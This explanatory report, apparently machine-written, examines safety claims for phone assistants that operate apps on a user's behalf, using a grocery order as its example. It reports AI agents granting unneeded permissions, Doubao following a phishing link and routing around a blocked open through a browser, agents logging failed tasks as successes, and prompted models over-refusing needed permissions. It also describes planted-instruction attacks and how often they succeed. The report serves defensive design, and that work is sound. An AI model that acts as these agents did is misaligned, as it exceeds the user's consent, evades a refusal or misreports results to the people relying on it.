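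The comparison is harder when an assistant can reach the same information by several routes. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says that Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows and "not the rest of your device". This describes app automation, but EFF found, as anoni.net reports, that a setting called Device Assistance also lets Gemini read notifications. Basic features such as timers need it, so EFF expects that most people have it on. Another setting lets Gemini use whatever is on the screen, and the owner can't turn it off for individual apps. A friend's message could therefore stay out of the virtual display and still reach Gemini as a notification. To support the claim about private messages, a tester has to close or monitor every route, including those unrelated to groceries.

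### When the assistant presses "Allow"

Permissions limit what the assistant can reach only if it can't grant them itself. While the assistant is placing an order, the store app might request access to the shopper's contacts "to share your basket with friends". The assistant may tap "Allow" to finish the order, as a shopper in a hurry might.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study from August, tested how often models do this when nobody is trying to trick them. The researchers took 67 tasks in five Android apps (Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Zoom and a music player called PiMusic) from AndroidLab, an existing test set. At the third step of each task, they replaced the screen with an imitation permission request. Each task ran with four kinds of request:

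- a necessary one, such as notifications for an alarm clock
- a minor convenience, such as calendar access so that Contacts can show birthdays
- an irrelevant one, such as contacts access so that Clock can share alarms with friends
- a high-risk one for an optional feature, such as microphone access so that the user can stop an alarm by voice.

The correct response was to allow the necessary requests and either deny the rest or refer them to the user. Three outside experts, who hadn't seen the researchers' labels, judged whether the agent should allow each of 24 requests, and any two of them agreed 95.8% of the time. The only disputed request was for the Contacts app to have phone access, which it needs to make calls but not to look up a number.

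The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite in 1,072 trials. The models received a labelled screenshot and the text of the screen, so that misreading the screen couldn't explain a bad decision. Their standard instructions didn't mention permissions. The researchers then repeated the tests with two added prompts. A brief prompt told the model to consider whether the task really required the permission. A four-step prompt told it to identify the task, identify the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and deny it if it wasn't.

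| Share of requests allowed | Gemini | Qwen | Doubao | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary, no guidance | 100.0% | 95.5% | 74.2% | 67.6% |
| Necessary, brief prompt | 94.0% | 92.6% | 68.2% | 34.9% |
| Necessary, four-step prompt | 31.8% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 16.2% |
| Unneeded, no guidance | 69.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% | 25.6% |
| Unneeded, brief prompt | 22.7% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 2.6% |
| Unneeded, four-step prompt | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

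Without guidance, every model allowed at least a quarter of the unneeded requests, and Gemini allowed all of them in Calendar and Contacts. Some models also denied requests that apps needed. Doubao, for example, allowed fewer than half of the notification requests that Clock needed for its alarms to go off.

The models were inconsistent as well as lenient. One experiment kept the request the same and changed only the name of the app making it. During a calendar task, the models allowed the request 26 times out of 32 when it came from Calendar and never when it came from PiMusic. During a music task, they allowed Calendar's request 9 times and PiMusic's 12, so simple trust in a familiar system app doesn't seem to explain the difference.

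The researchers also varied the task while keeping one odd request fixed, in which Calendar asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists. Qwen allowed it in none of 10 music tasks and 13 of 14 calendar tasks, and the other three models also allowed it more often in calendar tasks. In one calendar task, Gemini described the request as "a bit odd" in its written reasoning, then concluded that it had to allow it to proceed. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides, but the changed decisions are enough evidence that the task affects what a model will permit.

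The table also shows that the guidance led the models to refuse some permissions they needed. With the brief prompt, Gemini and Qwen dropped most of the unneeded permissions and kept nearly all the necessary ones, but GPT-5 lost about half of its necessary ones. With the four-step prompt, the models refused almost everything. For the grocery order, that might mean denying the store the location it needs to find the nearest branch.

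A few combinations of model and prompt did better in small follow-up tests. Gemini, shown worked examples, allowed all eight necessary calendar requests and none of the eight irrelevant ones. Doubao got the same score with structured instructions. But in the full trial, Doubao with the four-step prompt had allowed only 14.3% of the necessary calendar requests, so eight successes are weak evidence that the method is reliable. A separate prompt that told the model to act only as a strict permission checker did worse, allowing zero to two of the eight necessary requests, depending on the model.

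The study used only imitation requests, five apps and one research framework. It tested models through that framework rather than finished products such as Gemini on Android, which may handle permission requests differently. Newer models may also do better. Even so, the results give little support to a claim that relies on the model to guard the shopper's permissions. The researchers suggest a separate layer that intercepts each request, approves only well-tested, low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user, though they didn't build or test it. A simpler option is for the phone to ignore all of an assistant's taps on permission requests. That would interrupt the shopper more often, but a tester could check that it works in an afternoon.

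### Redesigning the phone around the assistant

Zou and colleagues think that fixes like these leave the basic problem in place. In their tests, Doubao opened a link in a phishing email without checking where it led. When the link failed inside the email app, Doubao copied the address and opened it in a browser. Nobody needed to break into the assistant, because it treated tapping a stranger's button as a reasonable next step, and its access to several apps let it keep trying.

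Their alternative, Aura, doesn't work by operating the screen. A central System Agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but doesn't operate any apps. Each app has its own App Agent, which works only within that app and has narrowly defined powers. A privileged part of the phone's software, the Agent Kernel, carries every message between the agents.

For the grocery order, the System Agent would ask the store's App Agent to prepare last Tuesday's order. The kernel would check the App Agent's identity against a registry, much as Google checks an app's certificate. It would screen the store's text for planted instructions before either agent used it in its reasoning, and would track which information came from untrusted sources. It would also compare the agents' steps with the original plan, intercept high-impact actions such as payment, and keep a record on the phone that nobody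 could later deny. The store's App Agent would have no access to text messages, so the sauce seller's request to copy one would fail unless the System Agent passed it on to the messaging app's agent.

On MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents, Aura completed 94.3% of low-risk tasks, against roughly 75% for Doubao, and was almost ten times faster. Attacks on Aura succeeded in 4.4% of high-risk tasks. The paper's figures for Doubao are inconsistent, with about 40% in the abstract and over 50% in the introduction. The gap is large either way, but it compares an experimental system designed around cooperative apps with a commercial product that has to work with apps as they are.

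A 4.4% success rate is still high for the strictest claims. Suppose that a million phones again run ten million errands a week, and that 1 errand in 10,000 encounters a planted instruction. Of those 1,000 attacks, 44 would succeed. If each led to an unapproved payment, the total would be more than four times the hypothetical limit of ten. A 40% success rate would lead to 400 such payments, so Aura would remove most of the problem, but the payment claim would need another barrier.

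Aura's main drawback is limited app coverage. Screen operation needs no work from an app's developer, which is how Google could add eight apps to its list in two days. Aura needs an App Agent with a registered identity and defined powers for every app, so the assistant couldn't use a store that lacked one. Zou and colleagues expect that developers will eventually compete to serve these assistants, but acknowledge that the companies behind large Chinese apps such as WeChat and Taobao resist them now, partly because an assistant bypasses the advertisements and recommendations that bring in money.

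A phone could use App Agents where they exist and operate other apps through the screen, as Gemini already does with connected apps. The shopper could then order from any store the assistant can operate, but the stronger evidence would apply only to stores with an App Agent. The phone would also have to prevent an attacker from forcing the assistant to use the screen instead, for instance by making the App Agent fail.

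## Getting consent from the apps it operates

An assistant that works through the screen can operate an app even if the app's developer objects. A shopper who asks it to order groceries has given permission, but it is less clear whether the grocery store must agree too. Chinese lawyers call a requirement that both agree "double authorisation". The store's consent matters for assurance whatever the law requires, because a store that objects can log the shopper out halfway through the order.

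### Doubao's trouble with other companies' apps

ByteDance's dispute with China's app companies began in December 2025, when it released a technical preview of its phone assistant on the nubia M153, an engineering prototype from the phone maker ZTE, which had given the assistant system-level permissions. 重庆商报's *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河* (2025), a Chongqing newspaper article, describes video tests in which the assistant compared prices by opening one shopping platform after another, as a person would, and then bought from the cheapest.

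Users soon reported login errors, crashes and repeated demands to prove they were human in apps such as WeChat, the shopping app Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), from the technology outlet GeekPark. In competitive games, the automation set off the developers' risk controls. A WeChat representative said that the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might be responsible, as Yicai Global reported in *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026).

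ByteDance then withdrew some features, restricting the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. This calmed the dispute but did not settle who should decide which apps the assistant could operate.

The consumer version followed on September 14, 2026, and the nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with it two days later. On September 24, owners who signed in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings began getting warnings about their "device environment". The game logged them out and briefly banned some of them for using third-party tools. The Doubao team apologised the next day but said the assistant had taken no action in the game. Journalists later found that the phone triggered the game's restrictions even with screen automation turned off. The cause is unconfirmed, but their finding suggests that the game was reacting to the phone rather than to anything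 the assistant did.

### A formal way to refuse

With the consumer version, ByteDance introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps. Previously, a developer who objected could only block the assistant, and users couldn't tell why it worked in one app but not in another. Developers can now set limits by app, page and intended action, by submitting a form or emailing Doubao. For example, the grocery store could let the assistant read the purchase history and fill the cart, but not use the checkout.

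For the first 30 days, other companies' apps were closed to the assistant by default. It could operate only system apps, those of ZTE and ByteDance, and a few others whose developers had agreed in advance, according to the news site Jiemian's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. On October 14 the default reversed, and Doubao said it would gradually open apps whose developers had not refused, according to risk. Developers can still refuse at any time. Doubao promises to respond within three working days and updates the list of refusals every Wednesday.

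The new default weakens the evidence that a developer has agreed. During the 30 days, the assistant could operate an independent app only if its developer had said yes. Now it may operate one whose developer has never heard of the protocol. An assurance case can cite a developer's explicit agreement, but not silence, as a sign that somebody has thought about what the assistant might do in the app.

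An app's refusal also depends on ByteDance to enforce it. Refusals that cover a whole app are fairly easy to enforce and test. Software can check the list of apps that have refused before the assistant opens one, and a tester can request an errand in each of those apps and search the logs for touches by the assistant. Limits on single pages are harder to enforce, because the assistant has to recognise a restricted page, such as a store's checkout, even after the store redesigns it.

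### Who refused, and why

The first list, on October 14, contained 151 apps. 极客公园 puts the first batch at 153 and the total after two updates that day at 155. Tencent accounted for 65 of the original 151, Alibaba for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. The others included the shopping app Pinduoduo, the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, and apps from two large banks and the three main telecom operators. Owners can still use all of these apps by hand.

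Doubao's list doesn't include the developers' reasons. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026), an article for the business outlet Yicai, connects the refusals to the risks in each sector. Social apps hold private conversations. Shops and delivery services face fraud, fake transactions and disputes over who is responsible for an order. Banks have strict rules on identity. Game companies have to stop cheating, and Tencent bans unauthorised third-party software from its games. For the AI apps, 吕 points to competition, since Doubao could use a rival's app to complete tasks and keep the user's attention for itself.

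These risks only partly explain the list. Tencent also refused access to its music app Kugou, where a wrong tap does little harm. The list omits the car-control apps of Chinese carmakers such as BYD and Nio and the apps of most big state banks, although mistakes there could be far more serious. The banks may simply be relying on their own security controls. 极客公园 sees a commercial pattern in which platforms that depend on visits to their own home pages tend to refuse, while those that mainly want orders tend to wait or allow access. JD.com, a large online retailer, has not refused access to any of its apps.

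A security concern can be valid even if the company raising it also has a commercial motive. WeChat contains other people's messages, regardless of what Tencent earns from the time users spend there. If a store's app blocks the assistant, the user's errand fails whether the store is protecting security or its advertising.

### Is the assistant just the user's tool?

*你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that most speakers at a seminar on AI agents at Fudan University's law school thought users should decide whether an agent may operate an app. Zhai Wei, a law professor, argued that today's agents have no strong will of their own and are tools the user directs, so when a user sends one to fetch personal data or complete a task in another app, the user is the one acting. Qu Ran, who studies consumer law, added that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing and selecting products as well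 as the final purchase, so a platform shouldn't be able to take away a tool for doing this merely because it uses AI.

The speakers broadly agreed that everyday errands need no second authorisation but that payments may need an extra safeguard. They found exceptions harder to define. Bao Dingyurui, another legal scholar, suggested treating what an agent communicates on a user's instructions as the user's own statement, with possible exceptions for public safety and major personal or property interests. Li Shigang of Fudan replied that people disagree about what counts as "major", and that a vague exception could make ordinary transactions less secure.

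Two lawyers at the seminar said that the real reason for blocking outside agents was commercial, and that "security" was often only the stated reason. Zhai thought a dominant platform might break China's competition law by refusing access without good reason. None of the speakers quoted came from a company on the refusal list, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

The tool argument works well for most of the grocery order. The shopper could open the purchase history and fill the cart by hand, and if the assistant does it instead, the store mainly loses the chance to show some advertisements. But the argument assumes that the assistant does what the shopper wants. If it picks a cereal the shopper never mentioned, or obeys the dishonest sauce seller, it is hard to say the shopper chose the result. The argument also leaves out other people. A shopper can't consent for a friend whose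 messages appear on the screen or an opponent in an online game.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US case has tested the same argument where the store had already refused access. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifying label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

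In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems while Amazon's lawsuit against it continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on Power Ventures, an earlier case in which a company kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. By that reasoning, a user's permission isn't enough once the site's owner has objected.

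On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. According to the opinion, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. The court reasoned that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", so it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under the two laws.

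The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

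The dispute is also about money. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Perplexity's remark that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, while developing its own shopping assistant, Rufus. But Amazon also said it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's automated traffic. An identifying label might have reduced that cost.

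A phone assistant that sends screenshots to a server works much like Comet's, so the court's reasoning may well extend to the grocery order. But FindLaw (2026) calls the ruling narrow. It concerned a temporary ban under computer access laws, and a store's terms of use raise separate questions of contract. The court also didn't order Amazon to admit the assistant, so a lawful order can still fail at the store's login page.

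### European rules on access

The European Union has dealt with a different barrier, between rival assistants and the phone. Ordinary Android apps can't simply copy what Gemini does, because Computer Control is open only to preinstalled assistants. The obvious alternative was Android's accessibility interface, which lets software read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities, but Google bans apps from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously.

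On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision under the Digital Markets Act that requires Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services free of charge. These include screen automation and the system behind app functions. Google must comply with most of the decision by August 1, 2027.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains the decision, describes consent differently for the two methods. It says app functions cover tasks that "the apps and the user have chosen to make available", but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. The duties fall on Google and don't oblige a supermarket to accept every assistant. Because of them, though, the supermarket may soon have a dozen assistants using its app instead of one, and need to tell them apart.

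Certification could help. Google may limit screen automation and four other sensitive features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards, and independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google. Google must publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the arrangement because Google will help decide which of its competitors qualify, and can suspend them. It also objects that conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" provide no measure that a regulator can test. The grocery store also couldn't tell from such a certificate how often an assistant orders the wrong thing.

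Apple (2026) opposed the Commission's draft in May. It argued that people can't meaningfully manage many overlapping permissions through consent screens, and that only the operating system can enforce protections across the whole phone. It proposed that outside assistants send their requests to a trusted agent within the operating system, which would carry out the authorised ones. Apple has an interest in this outcome because it fears that the EU will apply similar rules to the iPhone. Still, its point about consent screens is fair, and such an agent could also enforce a store's refusal without relying on each assistant's maker.

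### What Google and Apple let developers refuse

When it announced screen automation in February, Google (2026) said it was working with a small set of app developers. In its guide to Computer Control, Google tells developers that the user's permission is enough for an assistant to operate their app. The guide also states that an assistant's maker may limit which apps it automates, but it describes no way for a developer to opt out. A developer could ask Google to keep an app off its permitted list, but could not require Google to do so.

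| Method | If the developer does nothing | How the developer can refuse | Smallest unit of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, by screen | Closed for 30 days, then opened in stages | A form or email | A page or intended action |
| Gemini, by screen | Google may add the app to its list | No procedure in Google's guide | None |
| Gemini, by app function | Gemini has no function to call | Offer no function | One function |
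| Siri AI, by declared action | Siri AI has no action to call | Declare no action | One action |

Developers have much more say over app functions because they choose which ones to expose, as the Chinese version of Google's guide, *AppFunctions 概览*, explains. On Android, though, if the grocery store is on Google's list but offers no "reorder" function, Gemini can still place the same order through the screen. Siri AI acts only through declared actions, so on an iPhone the developer can refuse by leaving the function out.

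Developers on Apple's platform have less control over what Siri AI reads, because the phone's owner controls the "Excluded Apps" list. Google has also promised owners a switch for each app that Gemini automates. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026) describes new controls over agents on work phones, so an employer may be able to stop automation on its staff's phones, but an app's developer has no comparable setting.

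Doubao's protocol is the only one of these arrangements that gives developers a formal way to refuse screen operation. ByteDance's weak position is probably part of the reason, since Tencent and Alibaba had shown that they could make the phone much less useful.

### Turning an assistant away safely

A store can refuse an assistant only if it can recognise one. Gemini operates the grocery app on the shopper's own phone and through the shopper's own login, so fraud software has to guess from clues such as unusually regular taps or an unfamiliar type of device. A wrong guess can lock out an innocent customer. An assistant that identified itself would remove the guesswork, but Perplexity's choice shows why a maker might not want its assistant to do so. A plain label would also be easy to forge. A digital signature from the phone's operating system would be stronger evidence, much as a developer's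 certificate lets Google detect a counterfeit app.

The store also needs to know whom the assistant is acting for, since millions of people may use the same one. The phone could send a signed statement that the shopper has asked for a repeat of Tuesday's order today, for no more than $70. The store could then reject an attempt to buy a membership, because the shopper didn't request one, and could more easily spot a thief running a script with a stolen password. At the Fudan seminar, the lawyer Chi Cheng proposed a similar division by risk, in which the assistant would handle simple errands and the user would perform or separately confirm anything that disposes of property. He also wanted assistants' makers to keep complete logs.

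The timing of a store's refusal also matters. The shopper loses a few seconds if the store refuses before the assistant opens the purchase history, but a refusal after the assistant has added nine of the fourteen items leaves a partly filled cart that could spoil the next order. A safe refusal would come early, leave the cart as it was, and let the shopper keep using the account by hand.

A check for a human user is a poor way for a store to show whether it allows assistants, because the assistant can't tell whether the store objects to all assistants or just finds this session suspicious. The assistant should stop and hand over to the shopper. If the shopper passes the check and the assistant then resumes, the store may wrongly believe that a person is filling the cart, so the assistant should resume only where the store allows assistants.

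An assistant may also try to get around a refusal, as Doubao did when the phishing link wouldn't open in the email app. A shopping assistant could use the store's website or buy the groceries elsewhere. The software that enforces the refusal should end the errand and write the message to the shopper, for example, "This store doesn't accept orders from assistants. Nothing has changed in your cart." Letting the model write this message would be risky because agents often record failed tasks as successes.

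Test results should also report blocked errands separately. Suppose a tester requests 100 grocery orders, stores refuse 30 of them, and the assistant completes 63 of the other 70. Its maker could advertise a 90% success rate by excluding the refusals, although shoppers would get their groceries only 63% of the time. If the assistant told the shopper that five of the refused orders were on their way, those five would be safety failures, but the other 25 would not necessarily be.

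## Asking the user before acting

When a shopper asks for last week's groceries, a confirmation lets them catch details they haven't agreed to, such as a cereal with nuts or a delivery to their mother's house, before the store acts on them. Two of the five claims for the grocery order depend on this confirmation, because they count a wrong product or a charge as a failure only if the shopper didn't approve it. Both claims technically hold even if the shopper taps "OK" on a wrong cart without looking, so a tester has to decide what counts as approval.

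### What a confirmation has to show

This would be a poor prompt for the last step of the errand:

> **Your order is almost done. Continue?**
> [Yes] [Not now]

The shopper can't tell whether "Yes" opens the cart or pays for it. The prompt would look the same for the right groceries and for a $150 gift card. A better one would be:

> **Pay Greenway Market up to $66?**
> Changed: Oat Rings sold out. Replacement: Honey Nut Rings, **contains nuts**, $2.30 more
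> Other 13 items: same as last Tuesday
> Deliver to: Home, 18 Alder Road, today 5–7 pm
> Card ending 4242. Total now $64.30; weighing the fruit may add up to $1.70
> No membership or repeat order
> [Pay up to $66] [Change] [Cancel]

This prompt shows the real items, amount, recipient and account. It puts the substitution first because a shopper skimming fourteen lines could easily miss it, and the button is labeled with the action it performs.

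A detailed prompt protects the shopper only if its details come from a reliable source. If the model misreads the address and then writes the prompt, the shopper will approve "Home" while the groceries go to their mother's address. If the text comes from the app's page, a dishonest seller might be able to imitate the phone's own prompt. The phone's operating system should therefore draw the prompt where no app can alter it and take the details from the store's record of the order. It should also accept an answer only from the shopper, since an assistant that taps "Allow" on permission requests could also tap "Pay".

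The confirmation dialog that Android Developers recommends is part of the app's own interface. That makes sense for a store adding a model to its own app, but it works less well for an assistant operating another developer's app, because the assistant's maker doesn't control what that app displays.

An approval should cover only the action that follows it. If a stray tap doubles the milk a minute after the shopper approves the cart, the approval no longer matches the order, so the phone should ask again. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The store may accept the order because the user authorised the agent weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's maker. A saved login in the grocery app has the same weakness,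 because it identifies the shopper's account but not what they want today.

### When to ask

An assistant that asked before every step would interrupt the shopper fourteen times just to fill the cart. It would save the shopper little effort, and the shopper could easily miss the one prompt that mattered.

Asking only before serious actions is more practical. For the grocery order, those would be changing the address, accepting a substitute, joining a membership and paying. Designers can identify such actions fairly consistently, since Zhang and colleagues' annotators nearly always agreed on which ones need the user's approval. The assistant still has to recognise a serious action, which OpenAI's Operator sometimes failed to do. Contract terms are especially easy to overlook. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new open standard that records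 the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and blocks higher-risk choices until a person approves them. This standard could catch a free trial that turns into a paid membership.

The assistant should also ask when a request is ambiguous. If the shopper placed orders on Tuesday and Friday, asking "Which one?" at the start takes a few seconds and avoids filling the cart with the wrong items. But the assistant will ask only if the model detects the ambiguity. If it wrongly treats Friday as the only possible meaning, the assistant won't ask, so a tester can't rely on these questions to keep errors below a fixed limit.

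Having the assistant hand control to the user at payment gives stronger evidence of safety, because the assistant never needs to press the payment button. A tester can search the logs for any touch by the assistant on a payment button and count each one as a failure. But the user must still read the store's total and address, and the hand-over comes too late if the assistant has already placed an order by accidentally tapping "Buy now".

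These choices work best together. For an ordinary reorder, the assistant might need only the hand-over, but it would ask earlier if two orders fit the request or an item had sold out.

### What Gemini, Siri AI and Doubao do

Gemini's screen automation uses all of these methods except asking at every step. Google says on its help page that Gemini may ask for details before it makes a plan and, if needed, asks the user to approve the plan. It may then hand control to the user to sign in, create an account, enter passwords or payment details, or finalise a transaction. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes an address itself. Because Google says only that Gemini "may" or "aims to" take several of these steps, its description is weak evidence for an assurance case. Google also lists unnecessary hand-overs among Gemini's possible mistakes, so the assistant can ask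 too often as well as too rarely.

Google describes the payment step inconsistently. According to its help page, the user takes control to finalise the transaction. Its post on Android security describes Gemini as "designed to require user confirmation" before purchases, and its sales page has the user "tap to confirm". The last two descriptions could also fit a system in which Gemini presses the store's button after the user agrees. A tester of such a system would have to match every payment with an earlier approval of the same cart, which is much harder than checking that Gemini never pays.

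Google's broader errand service, Gemini Tasks, asks for confirmation at a different point, before every task that involves web browsing, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, which uses the service's earlier name. At that point the agent hasn't seen a price or filled a cart, so the user is only giving it permission to start. More people will now see this prompt because the service became free in six countries on November 17, as Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you*.

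With Siri AI, confirmation depends largely on the app's developer. Apple's App Intents system lets developers make an action pause until the user confirms it. One store's app could show the full cart before placing an order, while another's might show only "Place order?" Evidence from the first app would be of little use in assessing the second.

During the technical preview in December 2025, ByteDance said that Doubao paused at sensitive steps, such as payments and identity checks, so that the user could take over. This is the same basic design as Gemini's hand-over, and it also depends on the assistant recognising a payment page, however the store labels the button.

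### Spending caps and payment tokens

A hand-over requires the shopper to be there at the end. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, whether or not the user is present. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. On April 28, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its own work on agent payments, which draws on AP2 and a related Mastercard standard.

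The protocol's central document, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires the user's approval to go through a "Trusted Surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps of a purchase. With the shopper present, the grocery order would go like this:

1. The assistant fills the cart, and the store returns a digitally signed record of the checkout.
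2. The Trusted Surface shows the shopper the order and payment, and checks the shopper's identity, for example with a fingerprint.
3. When the shopper agrees, the Trusted Surface signs two approvals, called mandates. One is for the store and covers the order. The other covers the payment. Both contain a code computed from the store's record, so neither will match a different record.
4. The company that provides the payment method checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card details.
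5. The store compares the approved order with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

If the milk doubles after step 3, the cart no longer matches the shopper's approval and the store should refuse the order. The model can still choose the wrong cereal, but it can't show the shopper one cart and pay for another.

The protection is only as good as the Trusted Surface. AP2 allows one company to play every role, and in one version the assistant's maker signs the approval instead of the shopper. That signature shows that the maker's software recorded an approval, but an outside examiner would still need to check whether the shopper saw the right details. AP2 also does not specify what the checkout record must contain, so if a store omits the delivery address, the signed approval may not cover it.

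When the shopper is away, the assistant can pay within limits the shopper has approved in advance. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that apply to payment. A shopper might set them this way for a month of groceries:

| Limit | Setting | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed payee | Greenway Market | A purchase from another store | The wrong items from Greenway |
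| Amount range | Up to $70 an order | A $150 gift card | A $60 gift card |
| Recurrence | Weekly, four times | A fifth order | Four bad orders |
| Budget | $280 in total | Further spending after $280 | Losing the whole $280 |
| Payment date | This month | A payment next month | A payment on the wrong day this month |

A separate mandate can limit the order. The store and the payment companies have to check the limits with ordinary code, so the model can't get around them by persuasion. If an order doesn't clearly fit the limits, the store can return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the actual cart. The shopper could therefore be asked to approve a $74 order even if the model would not have asked.

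These caps help limit the size of each loss as well as its frequency, but they are weaker evidence of what the shopper wanted. PYMNTS points out that a traveller who sets a $3,000 limit for a holiday has agreed to the total but not to each booking. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

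The specification's examples could also lead a programmer to set a cap in the wrong unit. The specification defines the amount range in cents, and one example correctly gives $200 as 20000, but another gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed the second example might write a $70 cap as 70, which would block almost every order. The opposite mistake, reading 7000 as dollars, would raise the cap to $7,000. Testers should try an order just below the cap and another just above it.

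These caps work only where the store and the payment companies support the protocol. If Gemini taps "Place order" in an app that already holds the shopper's card, the store may treat it as an ordinary purchase and never ask for a mandate. When an assistant operates the screen this way, the shopper would need a limit enforced outside the app, such as a virtual card with a $70 maximum.

### Approving without reading

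People often approve things they haven't read. *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) studied the lists of permissions that Android then showed before installing an app, using an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android has since replaced those lists with requests that appear when an app needs a feature, so the figures are out of date. But the motive for approving without reading hasn't changed much, because users still have to get past the prompt to do what they want, such as buy groceries.

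People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it work without their approval of each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving every step to watching for problems. Someone whose phone assistant shops in the background is less likely to be watching.

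Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share with various online tools. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, five of which included data the task didn't need. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or always refuse.

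No participant made the right choice for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the items. Participants shared unneeded items about 78% of the time when they believed the items were necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had recognised them as unnecessary.

The conditions should have made participants careful. The researchers asked them about privacy first, warned them on every question that the assistant might collect too much, and put unneeded data in a quarter of the questions. But participants risked no real data, which may have made them more willing to share. They became somewhat more cautious when the requests included mistakes. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.

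Mistakes would be much rarer in a good product, which would make it harder for users to stay attentive. Suppose a shopper sees 30 prompts a week and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. The shopper will see a wrong prompt about once every 33 weeks. Across a million phones, the same rate produces 30,000 wrong prompts a week. If shoppers catch nine out of ten, 3,000 mistakes still go through each week.

If the designer removes 27 harmless prompts a week and keeps the three that matter, the shopper still sees a wrong prompt about every 33 weeks, but now 1 in 100 prompts is wrong. Each prompt should then be more worth reading, provided the designer has removed the right ones.

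### Predicting the answer

Wu and colleagues also tested whether software could answer some permission requests for the user. Their system gives OpenAI's o3-mini model a person's past decisions, age range, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy, along with suggestions based on people who made similar choices. The researchers trained and tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, using only answers of "always share" or "never share". They held back some of each person's decisions and checked whether the system could predict them.

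The system correctly predicted participants' decisions about whether to share 85.1% of the time. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of them and left the rest to the user. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any past decisions from the user and 77.7% with a history of one to four tasks. Participants chose to share in about 69% of the decisions, so a program that always said yes would have scored slightly higher than the system did without a history, though it would have been useless as a safeguard.

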